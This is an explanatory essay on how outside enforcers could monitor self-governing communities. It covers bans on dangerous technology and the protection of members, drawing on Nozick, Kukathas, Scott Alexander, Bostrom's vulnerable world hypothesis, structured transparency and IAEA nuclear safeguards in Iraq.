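# Monitoring self-governing communities to enforce bans on dangerous technology and protect their members

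## Two kinds of rule and the communities they bind

An autonomous community is a group that makes and enforces most of its own rules inside a wider legal or political order. Examples include a kibbutz and a colony of Hutterites, a Christian sect whose members own their goods in common. A state that has joined an arms treaty is in a similar position on a larger scale, since it runs its own affairs but has accepted a few obligations that outsiders may want to check.

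Political philosophers have described worlds made up of self-governing communities. In most of these worlds, a small set of rules, the common framework, binds every community whatever its own values, and an outside body, the enforcer, checks compliance and acts on breaches. But people often form such communities to be left alone, and an enforcer that leaves them alone cannot tell whether they are keeping the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* lists among the key questions in its field when third parties such as the state are permitted to intrude on an association. Three well-known models contain surprisingly little on the separate question of how the third party would know there was anything to intrude on.

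### Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander

The American philosopher Robert Nozick set out his "framework for utopia" in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He doubts that one kind of life would be best for everyone on a list that includes Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Lubavitcher Rebbe, Hugh Hefner and thirty-odd others. Even if one were, he argues, nobody could identify it by reasoning alone. People have to try communities out and leave the ones they dislike, so that bad communities shrink and others copy the good ones. Nozick calls this process a filter. A community inside the framework may impose many restrictions that he would never allow a state to impose, such as limiting which books circulate, regulating sex, or refusing to let a member opt out of equal sharing.

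Nozick leaves it to the central authority to stop communities from invading one another, settle the conflicts they cannot settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. He recognises that the right to leave is complicated. A member may want to go after the community has paid for his training on the understanding that he would stay, or after committing an offence for which it wants to punish him. Children are a harder case, because they must somehow learn what other ways of living exist, even if their home community thinks it important that they never hear of the sexually free one a hundred miles away. Nozick also asks how anyone could ensure that the central authority does its job and nothing more, but he puts the question aside because he has "nothing special to add" to the literature on checks and balances.

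Nozick does not discuss how the authority would learn of a breach. This gap hardly matters for invasions, because the people under attack will report them, but it matters a good deal for the right to leave. A member whose neighbours have locked her in cannot easily report anything, and a child who has never heard of other communities has no reason to try. Nozick's filter depends on members being able to leave, so if a breach of that right goes undetected, the filter cannot correct the community's other faults.

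The political theorist Chandran Kukathas wants a central authority with even less power. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as many islands, each with its own authority, in a sea of mutual toleration. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) quotes his description of a society that is "neither the creation nor the object of control of any single authority". Its members may associate with whom they like and may leave, and Kukathas rules out slavery and physical coercion. In *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* (2006), Andrew Fagan reads the book as limiting political authority to upholding the legal framework within which groups live in peace. On his reading, the only thing that authority may not tolerate is a community that stops its members from leaving. In a 2002 passage that Baccarini and Perhat quote, Kukathas concedes that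 genital mutilation and ritual scarring could go on in such a society, and that it leaves children "at the mercy of their groups".

Kukathas came closer than either of the other two to the question of detection in a later article, *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009), which compares two imaginary societies. In the Federation of Liberty, nobody may use force except in defence of person or property. Some of its communities may keep slaves. Outsiders may broadcast the news of freedom to them, but the masters may jam the signal. A slave may appoint an agent to come to the rescue, but Kukathas notes that would-be agents have no right to inspect the premises or records of people they suspect, and may not use force even to find out whether anyone inside wants their help. In the Union of Liberty, by contrast, outsiders may intervene wherever people have lost liberties that they never agreed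 to give up. This requires a central judicial body with the last word on what liberty means, and Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture it.

He chooses the Federation, though not happily, because a power set up to do good may not do it. The most libertarian constitution the world has known, he remarks, permitted slavery. This is a serious argument, and it means that the enforcer's ignorance in his model is deliberate. He counts forcible inspection as a form of aggression, so toleration requires accepting some ignorance. But the Federation is harsher than the archipelago of 2003, where blocking exit was the one intolerable act. In the Federation, a community has no right to recover members who escape, but nobody may force their way in to free those it prevents from leaving. The principle also deals poorly with external threats. It allows force in self-defence, but it is hard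 to see how it could give anyone a right to inspect a neighbour's workshop to learn whether an attack is coming.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the central government the most to do. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard gives islands to any group of like-minded people large enough to found a colony, then sets up a united government, UniGov, over them all. UniGov has an army that crushes any community that invades another. It also stops communities from emitting carbon that would ruin the rest, and from broadcasting media to people who have chosen to live without it. Alexander considers children its most important responsibility. UniGov enforces "pretty strict laws on child-rearing", and every child attends a class in which a UniGov representative describes the other communities and explains how to reach the nearest embassy. Anyone who asks at an embassy can leave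 their community free of charge. If a community tries to hold someone back, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field".

Nearly all of this depends on visible breaches, such as an invasion or an unwanted broadcast, or on people who come forward, such as those who reach the embassy for help. Alexander does not explain how UniGov would measure carbon or learn that a family had broken the child-rearing laws. The class is the nearest thing to an inspection in any of the three models, since it puts an outsider in regular contact with every child. But he presents it only as a way to bring information into the community, and never suggests that the teacher should report anything back. Even so, the class is a large exception to his rule that each community decides how much contact it has with the rest of the world. He is also unsure how many people would ever use their right to leave, and what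 that right requires in practice is a separate dispute.

### What the rules protect

UniGov's varied duties are easier to understand when sorted by whom they protect. Some framework rules protect people outside the community. The important ones here are technology restrictions, which are rules against making, holding or using a technology that could harm outsiders on a large scale. A ban on building nuclear weapons is the clearest example. Alexander's UniGov has no such rule, since it forbids wars but not weapons. However, *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a 2026 Substack essay, connects UniGov with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and with proposals for a similar agency to police AI research.

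Other rules protect insiders, the community's own members. The harm floor is the minimum protection the framework guarantees each person, even against their own community. For example, a child who needs a blood transfusion should get one whatever the parents believe. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (*Policy* magazine, 2003), a largely friendly review of Kukathas's book, the reviewer disagrees with him on this point. The reviewer wants the state to step in when an association refuses children medical care, and to "exit the child" if parents fall below a minimal standard.

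A ban on weapons of mass destruction requires a community to respect its neighbours' safety, which almost any view of toleration already requires. A harm floor is harder to justify because it governs how a community treats its own people, and the community can reply that outsiders are imposing their values. Baccarini and Perhat answer with a list from the political theorist Brian Barry, who observed that people in every age have done much the same things to one another out of revenge or hatred: inflicting physical pain, taking away liberty, denying food and water, and cutting off body parts. If everyone uses these as punishments, everyone must regard them as bad. That seems right and supports a low floor, but it does not settle borderline cases. Kukathas points out that communities disagree about when childhood ends, so an enforcer with an agreed list of harms would still have to decide who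 counts as a child.

For monitoring, the most important difference between the two kinds of rule is who can notice a breach. When a community secretly builds a weapon, the people in danger live elsewhere and cannot see it, while those who can see it may all be in favour. Nobody has a grievance until the weapon is used. When a community breaches the harm floor, the victim is present but may be a small child, or may not know that life could be different. Baccarini and Perhat imagine a woman called Meliha who hates the life her community gives her but stays because she has never heard of any other, so she will not ask outsiders for help. The evidence also differs. A bomb needs materials and equipment, which take up space and have to be obtained from somewhere, whereas a refusal to call a doctor is an omission in a private house.

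Alexander gives both kinds of rule to one enforcer, UniGov, and the Substack essay warns against this. It argues that the nuclear agency gets into suspicious countries because it wants only one thing there, and that if campaigners used it to promote women's rights in Iran, Iran would get nuclear weapons and still not be feminist. The essay adds two American examples: climate activists who lost credibility by tying carbon limits to racial equality, and a federal government that took on health, education and welfare and now, in the essay's view, manages neither these nor its wars well. The essay does little to demonstrate these causal links, and it describes UniGov as only a guardian of exit rights, when Alexander's text gives it several other jobs. The worry is still reasonable, because a community that would admit an inspector of laboratories may refuse one who also asks about its children.

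### Deterrence and prevention

An enforcer can deter breaches by making them unattractive, or it can stop them from being completed. Deterrence works if a breach is likely enough to be discovered afterwards and the punishment is heavy enough. In the simplest case, a community gains G from breaking a rule, loses L if the enforcer finds out, and faces a probability p of discovery. The community can expect to end up worse off from a breach when p × L is greater than G. If the loss is twenty times the gain, the enforcer need only discover slightly more than one breach in twenty. Heavier punishment can therefore make up for less observation, and this is presumably why UniGov punishes breaches by burning cities, since it observes so little.

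The substitution has limits because it assumes that people weigh the consequences of breaking a rule, and these communities often exist so that their members can follow their conscience. Kukathas stresses, as the *Policy* review notes, that people sometimes prefer death to acting against their conscience. A collective penalty also falls on the wrong people when the rule is part of the harm floor. If UniGov burns a city because it held a daughter captive, her younger sisters lose their home too.

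The more basic limit is that deterrence allows some breaches to happen and deals with them afterwards, through punishment and perhaps compensation. That is good enough for many rules. A community that has emitted too much carbon this year can emit less next year, and one that has withheld a member's wages can pay them. But nobody can compensate a child who has died for want of a transfusion, reverse a genital mutilation, or recover a pathogen that has escaped. Where the harm is irreversible, discovery afterwards comes too late for the victim, so the enforcer has to find the breach before it is complete. Some rules of each kind require such prevention, including bans on dangerous pathogens, which protect outsiders, and bans on genital mutilation, which protect insiders.

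To prevent a violation, the enforcer needs to know much more, and to know it early. Suppose a forbidden weapon takes six months to build from the first visible step, and the enforcer needs one month to react. Even inspectors who never miss a sign must then visit at least every five months, or a project begun just after a visit could be finished before anyone can stop it. A child who needs blood may have only hours, so scheduled visits are no use and someone already there has to call for help. The early signs are also ambiguous. A uranium enrichment plant may be meant for power stations, and a family that keeps away from doctors may simply be healthy. To catch violations in time, the enforcer has to look at lawful activity, most of it by people who will never break the rule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that for some technologies this could end in watching everyone, while others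 reply that the checks can be narrow.

### Four questions

Whether a check can be narrow depends on the rule and the means of checking, so each case has to be examined separately. Four questions make the cases comparable: what the enforcer looks for, what else it learns while checking, what harm an error causes, and who can report a problem.

An enforcer may look for an object, a quantity, an act or a person's state of health. Verification means establishing whether a particular rule is being kept, and unlike general observation, it can stop once that question is answered. The question is hard to settle for a rule such as "no cruelty to children", which, unlike a limit on uranium, gives no number to check against.

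Enforcers also learn things they were not looking for. An inspector who comes to count containers sees who works in the building, and a social worker who comes about one child meets the siblings and sees what hangs on the walls. Such visits can reveal trade secrets or religious practices. It matters who keeps this information and whether anyone can later use it for another purpose, because a community that fears such use has a reason to resist even a check it would pass.

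An enforcer can miss a real breach or accuse people who have done nothing wrong. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people or acts that a check wrongly flags. Even a low rate can produce many false alarms if the check covers a whole population. The harm from a false alarm varies enormously. It may be a delayed delivery for a laboratory or the removal of a child from a family.

Finally, the alarm may come from a current or former member, a neighbour, a supplier who finds an order strange, or a machine. An enforcer that can rely on one of these sources may be able to stay outside the community until an alarm is raised. It then has to consider what happens to a person who spoke up and still lives in the community.

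## Bostrom's case for watching everyone, and the reply that checks can be narrow

Bostrom's argument is about technology restrictions. Luckily, making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make one from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. No government could have taken such ordinary things out of circulation, and any inventive science student could soon have worked out the method. He expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities.

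### The premises

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

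The semi-anarchic condition has three features. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly rejects. Second, states have no reliable way to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Many actors want money, power or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would lose a great deal themselves.

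Not every black ball would require watching everyone. Some would cause damage by accident, as when a physics experiment that experts thought safe destroys the planet (Type-0). The experimenters would have permission, so surveillance would not stop them. Others would tempt governments, such as a weapon that lets whichever state strikes first win safely (Type-2a). Preventing its use requires a way to hold states to an agreement. Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic surveillance could make things worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states with firm control of their own populations. A technology may also do harm through many small acts combined, as carbon emissions would if the climate were far more sensitive than it is (Type-2b). Emissions build up slowly, so the authorities can penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

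The easy bomb is Bostrom's example of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. The enforcer has to stop nearly every attempt before it succeeds, and anyone might make one. Bostrom finds each milder remedy too weak. Penalties do not deter people who accept their own ruin, and secrecy fails because others will rediscover the method. Controlling materials works well when the ingredients are scarce, but the easy bomb has no chokepoint (a scarce material, machine or supplier that a forbidden activity depends on and that an enforcer can check). The case for universal surveillance depends on there being no chokepoint, so real nuclear weapons, which have one, do not support it.

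### The freedom tag

Bostrom describes what sufficient monitoring might look like in a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Bostrom says the Orwellian name is intentional. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

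The system has some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them, and software and human supervisors check the officers for abuse. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests sending an anonymised clip to 100 random citizens and giving the authorities the full version only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves a closer look. These protections limit what officials see, but the cameras still record everything, including prayers and family quarrels.

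Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the total would have been $1.08 trillion. World GDP that year was a little under $90 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the share about 1.2 per cent. Adjusted for purchasing power, which counts a dollar for more where prices are low, GDP was above $130 trillion and the share about 0.8 per cent. The claim therefore holds only with the purchasing-power adjustment, though the sum is affordable on either measure.

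Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But his argument supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly rejects, and using the tags for routine policing would go well beyond that. It would also abandon the narrow mandate that, according to the Substack essay on UniGov, gets inspectors admitted.

If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom writes, it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without the machinery to prevent it. He says a state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent" member of the international community, comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates. By that standard, Kukathas's Federation of Liberty would also be delinquent, because nobody there may force an inspection on a neighbour.

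Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build such a system. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a comment under *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader complains that critics often miss this, and that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a black ball of the relevant kind exists. The reader is right but leaves out Bostrom's point about timing. A dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning, while a worldwide monitoring system would take many years to build, so in some scenarios the system has to exist before anyone can show that it is needed. Bostrom suggests that governments might build the capacity in advance and leave it mostly unused.

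### One plotter in a million

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a population of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. Suppose a detector catches 99.9 per cent of them and has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, which would be remarkable for software that infers intentions from behaviour. It would find 7,992 of the 8,000, but it would also flag about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every person it correctly identified.

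The number of innocent people flagged per plotter found is about f / (b × d), where f is the false positive rate, b is the share of plotters in the population and d is the share of plotters that the detector catches. Because b is so small, even a tiny f means that many innocent people are flagged for each plotter found.

Bostrom thinks that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up "a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter". The detector would need a false positive rate near 0.01 per cent to reach that ratio, and the authorities would still imprison about 800,000 innocent people.

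These figures assume that each person is tested once, but the freedom tag would monitor its wearer all day. If the software made one independent judgement per person per day at the original rate of 0.1 per cent, it would raise about 8 million false alarms daily, and an ordinary person could expect one every 1,000 days. Most false alarms would end with a short conversation, since an officer reviews the feed before anyone makes an arrest. Suppose that, after the original single test, officers clear 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged and recognise 99 per cent of the plotters flagged. About 80,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion, only ten per plotter, but the officers would have let about 80 plotters go, on top of the 8 that the software missed.

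The harm done by missed plotters depends on the weapon. If each plotter who gets through destroys one city, eight successes would be a catastrophe but far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. With a pathogen that kills billions, one success is enough to cross it. For a 99 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000 plotters, if they act independently, the system's chance of missing each one must be no more than about one in 800,000. It is hard to see how anyone could show in advance that a detector was this reliable, because there are too few real plotters to test it on.

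### Smaller threats and better defences

Bostrom offers no data for the figure of one in a million. He mentions Al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons, but these examples show only that the residual exists, not how large it is. It may well be smaller than he supposes, because a dangerous person needs skill and means as well as a motive, and many terrorists want concessions that a ruined world could not give them. A smaller residual would reduce the danger, but it would also mean more false alarms for each real plotter. With one plotter in 100 million, there would be only 80 in the world, and the same detector would flag 100,000 innocent people for each of them.

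The size of the residual may also depend on how governments behave. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Gradually tightening surveillance could therefore create some of the people it was meant to catch. His main illustration is fictional, and he does not try to measure the effect. A system that stopped half of all plotters would achieve nothing if it doubled their number, but one that stopped 99.9 per cent would still be worth having, on this count alone, unless it multiplied their number a thousandfold. The objection is therefore strongest against partial, gradually expanding surveillance,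 which is also the kind most likely to come first.

Ćirković wants governments to reduce the residual by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalising people. Bostrom expects little from changing motives. He estimates that halving the residual would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many plotters it would take to cause a disaster with a future technology. Halving the number of plotters reduces it by only about a third of one order of magnitude, so in many cases more than enough would remain.

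Ćirković's other proposal is to identify the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares Bostrom to a car owner who despairs because a car has thousands of parts, when a good mechanic knows roughly how they fit together and which ones fail. Researchers could similarly map which technologies depend on which, and governments could then avoid dangerous lines of development. Bostrom partly agrees, since he favours slowing risky technologies and speeding up protective ones. However, he notes that studying a risk helps only if someone acts on the findings, and that it may spread dangerous knowledge.

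*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) illustrates that worry with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each under a thin protective coat. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, and the idea would seem absurd to them until they understood a good deal of chemistry. By then they would know how to start one that could spread across the planet. For what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", a detailed map may come close to being the recipe. A coarse map could still be useful if it showed a government which laboratories to watch.

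Defensive technology could make much of the watching unnecessary. Nielsen points out that a thing's destructiveness depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is far less dangerous where people have fire-resistant materials and fire brigades. Similarly, better air filters and faster outbreak detection, both of which Bostrom favours, would make a released pathogen less deadly whoever released it, without anyone having to look inside homes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences, because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom says that for some weapons an adequate defence may never exist. These are reasons not to rely on defence alone, but using it wherever it works would still leave fewer technologies for an enforcer to monitor.

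### Who controls the system

Bostrom concedes most of the case against the people who would run the Panopticon. Surveillance could help despots crush rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose itself on people with unusual lives or beliefs. Many autonomous communities fit that description. A captured world government might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way to live, which would end Nozick's filter. Bostrom even considers a ruler whose AI police can suppress any resistance and who no longer needs human workers. Such a ruler could kill much of the population without fear of revolt, though Bostrom thinks the ruler would usually have less reason to do so.

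Leaving the system on standby would not remove the danger. Bostrom quotes a warning that if homes had compulsory cameras that police could switch on only with a warrant, the cameras would still be there when a worse government took over, even after years of scrupulous use. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a cruder one launched in a panic. He adds that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting anyway. The first reply assumes that the careful project's safeguards would survive a panic, so its strength depends largely on what those safeguards are.

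Nielsen asks whether surveillance could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as the ones people have now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though he means very strong guarantees, not literal proof. He is hopeful because he thinks most existing systems are poorly designed. They usually have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among parties with different motives, so there are obvious improvements to make.

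### Structured transparency

Bostrom himself suggests such a design. Several independent parties would have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would receive only the information needed for a decision. He calls this structured transparency, a term the engineer Eric Drexler proposed. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it as enforcing agreed standards about who should know what, when, and what they may do with it. Ben Garfinkel (2018), who co-wrote the paper, had explained the idea in a talk with the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb sees everything else in it. If a dog sniffs the bag first, the officer opens it only when the dog barks, and a perfectly accurate dog would reveal nothing about the other bags except that they contain no bomb.

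Most information does not come so neatly separated. Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty partly to the copy problem: whoever receives a piece of information can pass it on or use it for something else, and the giver has no technical means of stopping them. They also describe a bundling problem, in which the relevant fact usually arrives with irrelevant ones. A driving licence proves that a customer is old enough to drink, but also shows the barman her name and address. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, add the edit problem, in which the holder of a record may alter it before handing it over. A trusted inspector could deal with all of these by examining the full records and reporting only the answer. But the inspector would then know more than anyone else, and someone would have to watch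 the inspector, which is known as the recursive oversight problem.

One of Garfinkel's examples shows how a design can get round these obstacles. Someone has robbed three banks, and the police want to know whose phone was near all of them. Traditionally, they would collect the records of every phone near each bank, covering tens of thousands of people, and search for numbers that appear three times. A method published in 2014 compares the lists in encrypted form and reveals only the numbers they have in common, perhaps one or two. Trask and colleagues divide the task of controlling such a flow into five parts:

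- *Input privacy* means that whoever processes the information cannot read it. In the robbery case, the phone companies' lists stay encrypted throughout the search.
- *Output privacy* means that nobody can work backwards from the answer to other facts about the people in the data. For statistics, a technique called differential privacy can put a strict limit on this risk.
- *Input verification* shows that the information comes from the right source. A digital signature could prove that a list really came from the phone company.
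- *Output verification* shows that the computer ran the agreed search and no other, so an outside auditor can check the police without seeing the records.
- *Flow governance* settles who can change the rules, for example by requiring a judge's approval for each new search.

Some of the mathematics behind input privacy is simple. Suppose three communities hold 5, 8 and 2 kilograms of a controlled material, and an enforcer may learn only the total. The first community splits its 5 into three random-looking numbers that add up to 5, such as 12, −9 and 2. It keeps one and gives one to each of the others, who split their own figures in the same way. Each community then adds up the three numbers it holds and publishes the result. The published results add up to 15, and nobody has seen another community's figure. More elaborate versions, known as secure multi-party computation, can in principle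 carry out any calculation on hidden data.

Tools like these help most with the bundling and recursive oversight problems. Trask and colleagues accept that nothing can fully solve the copy problem, because whoever receives the answer can still repeat it. They also warn that a precise information flow may serve a bad purpose. A manipulative company could study its users through flawless encryption and still exploit what it learned, so anyone who calls a flow ideal should specify whom it is ideal for.

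Drexler's essay *Security without Dystopia* focuses more on the institutions around the data. A query budget limits how many questions investigators may ask, which makes mass surveillance impossible even for officials who want it. Filters block questions outside the permitted subject. Time windows open recent data for active threats and seal older records, or delay the release of sensitive data until overseers can safely study it. Multi-key permissions divide the power to unlock information among several parties, so no agency can act alone. In his sketch of a domestic security system, AI software searches rich sources of data inside a sealed environment but can report only specific signs of a threat. Investigators may then ask a limited number of questions about that case, and substantial evidence unlocks more, as with a subpoena. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests also wiping the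 AI monitors' memories. Drexler admits that large systems of this kind would be complex and have more ways to fail, and that people would need good reasons to trust them.

This answers the fear of an all-seeing police force well, but it only partly answers Bostrom. The bomb-sniffing dog can search for explosives alone because they have a smell. Drexler's system limits only what it releases to people, and its software would still have to examine nearly everyone's life if the forbidden weapon had no distinctive ingredient. A community that objects to being recorded would still object if only a machine were watching.

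Encryption also doesn't make the detector more accurate. If the detector flags 8 million innocent people and 7,992 plotters, and the query limit allows investigators to examine 100,000 of these cases chosen at random, they will find about 100 plotters. A limit high enough to find nearly all of them would permit the mass searches it was supposed to prevent. Query limits therefore suit checks that rarely raise false alarms, usually checks for something scarce and recognisable.

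Multi-key permissions also raise the question of whether an autonomous community should hold a key to its own records. If its consent is required, it can block any search, but if it has no key, it has to trust the outsiders who do. A compromise would be to give keys to five parties, including the community, and let any three authorise a search, so that the community has a say but cannot block a search alone.

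Even a well-governed system depends on the recordings it receives. A digital signature can prove that a recording came from a particular camera and was not altered afterwards, but not that the camera was pointing at the right room or that the community has no second laboratory without a camera. Someone may still have to go and look.

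## Nuclear inspection: counting material and checking warheads without seeing them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent inspectors to nuclear sites since the 1960s. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and they open all their nuclear material to the agency's checks, known as safeguards. The IAEA reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and that its staff carried out more than 3,000 field checks in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That averages eight or nine checks a day worldwide, which is far less monitoring than Bostrom's freedom tags, which would record everyone all the time.

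### Counting material

The agency can manage with so few checks because bomb material is scarce. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosion, and raising that share (enrichment) takes an industrial plant. Plutonium forms in reactors, and extracting it requires dissolving intensely radioactive spent fuel. A government that has neither material cannot build a bomb, whatever its intentions or expertise.

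According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency's analysts list the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain enough material for one weapon, without judging whether the state intends to take any of them. Inspectors don't have to guess at motives, unlike the detector in Bostrom's Panopticon.

The checks start from what the state declares. It gives the IAEA the design of each plant, and inspectors walk through the building to confirm that it matches. The operator divides the plant into areas, records everything that enters or leaves each one, and stops at intervals to measure what is physically there. The difference between the books and the measurement is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

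MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A plant that started an accounting period with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 40 and shipped 35 should hold 105. If the operator finds only 103, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kilograms. Inspectors check the plant's records and measure some of the material with their own instruments.

Two missing kilograms don't prove a theft, because measurements are imperfect and material collects in pipes and filters where it is hard to measure. Reactor fuel is easy to account for because it comes in separate assemblies that an inspector can count. Material is harder to account for in plants that handle powders and liquids. Suppose the MUF at such a plant has a standard error of 5 kilograms, and inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of accusing an honest operator. They can raise the alarm only when the MUF exceeds about 8.2 kilograms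 (1.645 × 5). If someone has taken 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb by the IAEA's estimate, the inspectors will detect the loss slightly less than half the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of being detected, the loss would have to be about 16.5 kilograms.

Seals and cameras make up for some of this weakness. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera in a storage hall records whether anyone has moved a cask. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and it saves them from measuring everything again at each visit. A state can still try to cheat, and the IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsifying shipping records, installing dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. While looking for such tricks, inspectors mostly learn industrial details, such as floor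 plans and production rates, which an operator may want to keep confidential but which reveal little about how anyone lives.

How often inspectors come depends largely on two figures. The significant quantity is the approximate amount of material that the IAEA considers might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

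| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, in pure compounds such as oxides | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The faster a state could convert the material, the more often inspectors need to check it. In a letter to Iran, the IAEA (2025) gave one month as its goal for detecting the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more). That is longer than the conversion times for metal and pure compounds, yet under IAEA guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should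 roughly match conversion time. A state would also need time to move the material and assemble the weapon, but a well-prepared state might still finish between two visits.

The quantities are also open to dispute. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that 8 kilograms is not the minimum for a plutonium bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4. If the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. The choice of figure therefore depends partly on money. A state able to make a bomb from 5 kilograms could in principle take that much even if the inspectors met all their targets.

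### What inspectors missed in Iraq

A state's nuclear accounts can balance and still leave out an entire programme. Iraq had joined the NPT, and in the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to open its weapons programmes to inspection, and the IAEA found that it had been trying several ways of enriching uranium. The biggest shock, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, was a vast programme of electromagnetic separation, which uses huge magnets to sort uranium atoms by mass. Some of the programme's buildings stood at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, where the IAEA had been inspecting reactor fuel, but routine inspections gave its staff no right to enter neighbouring buildings.

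Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* lists many hints of Iraq's nuclear programme: press reports of nuclear smuggling, unexplained events at Iraqi facilities, Saddam Hussein's public statements of his nuclear ambitions, and Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards*, a Stanford paper, says people had suspected the programme but grossly underestimated it. Pursuit partly blames the IAEA's state of mind, but the rules would have hampered even a suspicious inspector, because staff at the time had to judge compliance from declarations and inspections alone and could not consider press reports.

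Iraq resisted inspection at first, even after its military defeat. In June 1991, the Iraqi military refused to let a team led by chief inspector David Kay into an army barracks. The IAEA had chosen the site using other governments' analysis of overhead images. The agency's director general then went to Iraq, and on 7 July the government declared its enrichment work, though it still denied wanting weapons. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) has photographs of Kay talking to officers after the refusal and of the enormous magnet poles that inspectors found.

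According to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, the weapon-related inspections in Iraq, South Africa and Libya were not normal inspections in the legal sense. In Iraq, the inspectors had their powers because the country had lost a war and the Security Council had imposed them. Few states would voluntarily give inspectors such powers.

The deeper inspections seem to have been accurate. Baute reports in *Timeline IRAQ* that up to March 2003 the IAEA had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme since 1998. The United States invaded that month anyway, and its own investigators later found no revived programme either.

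### The Additional Protocol

Before 1991, inspectors mainly checked whether a state's declaration was correct. Iraq's was incomplete, and completeness is much harder to check. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme that led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can adopt in addition to its existing agreement.

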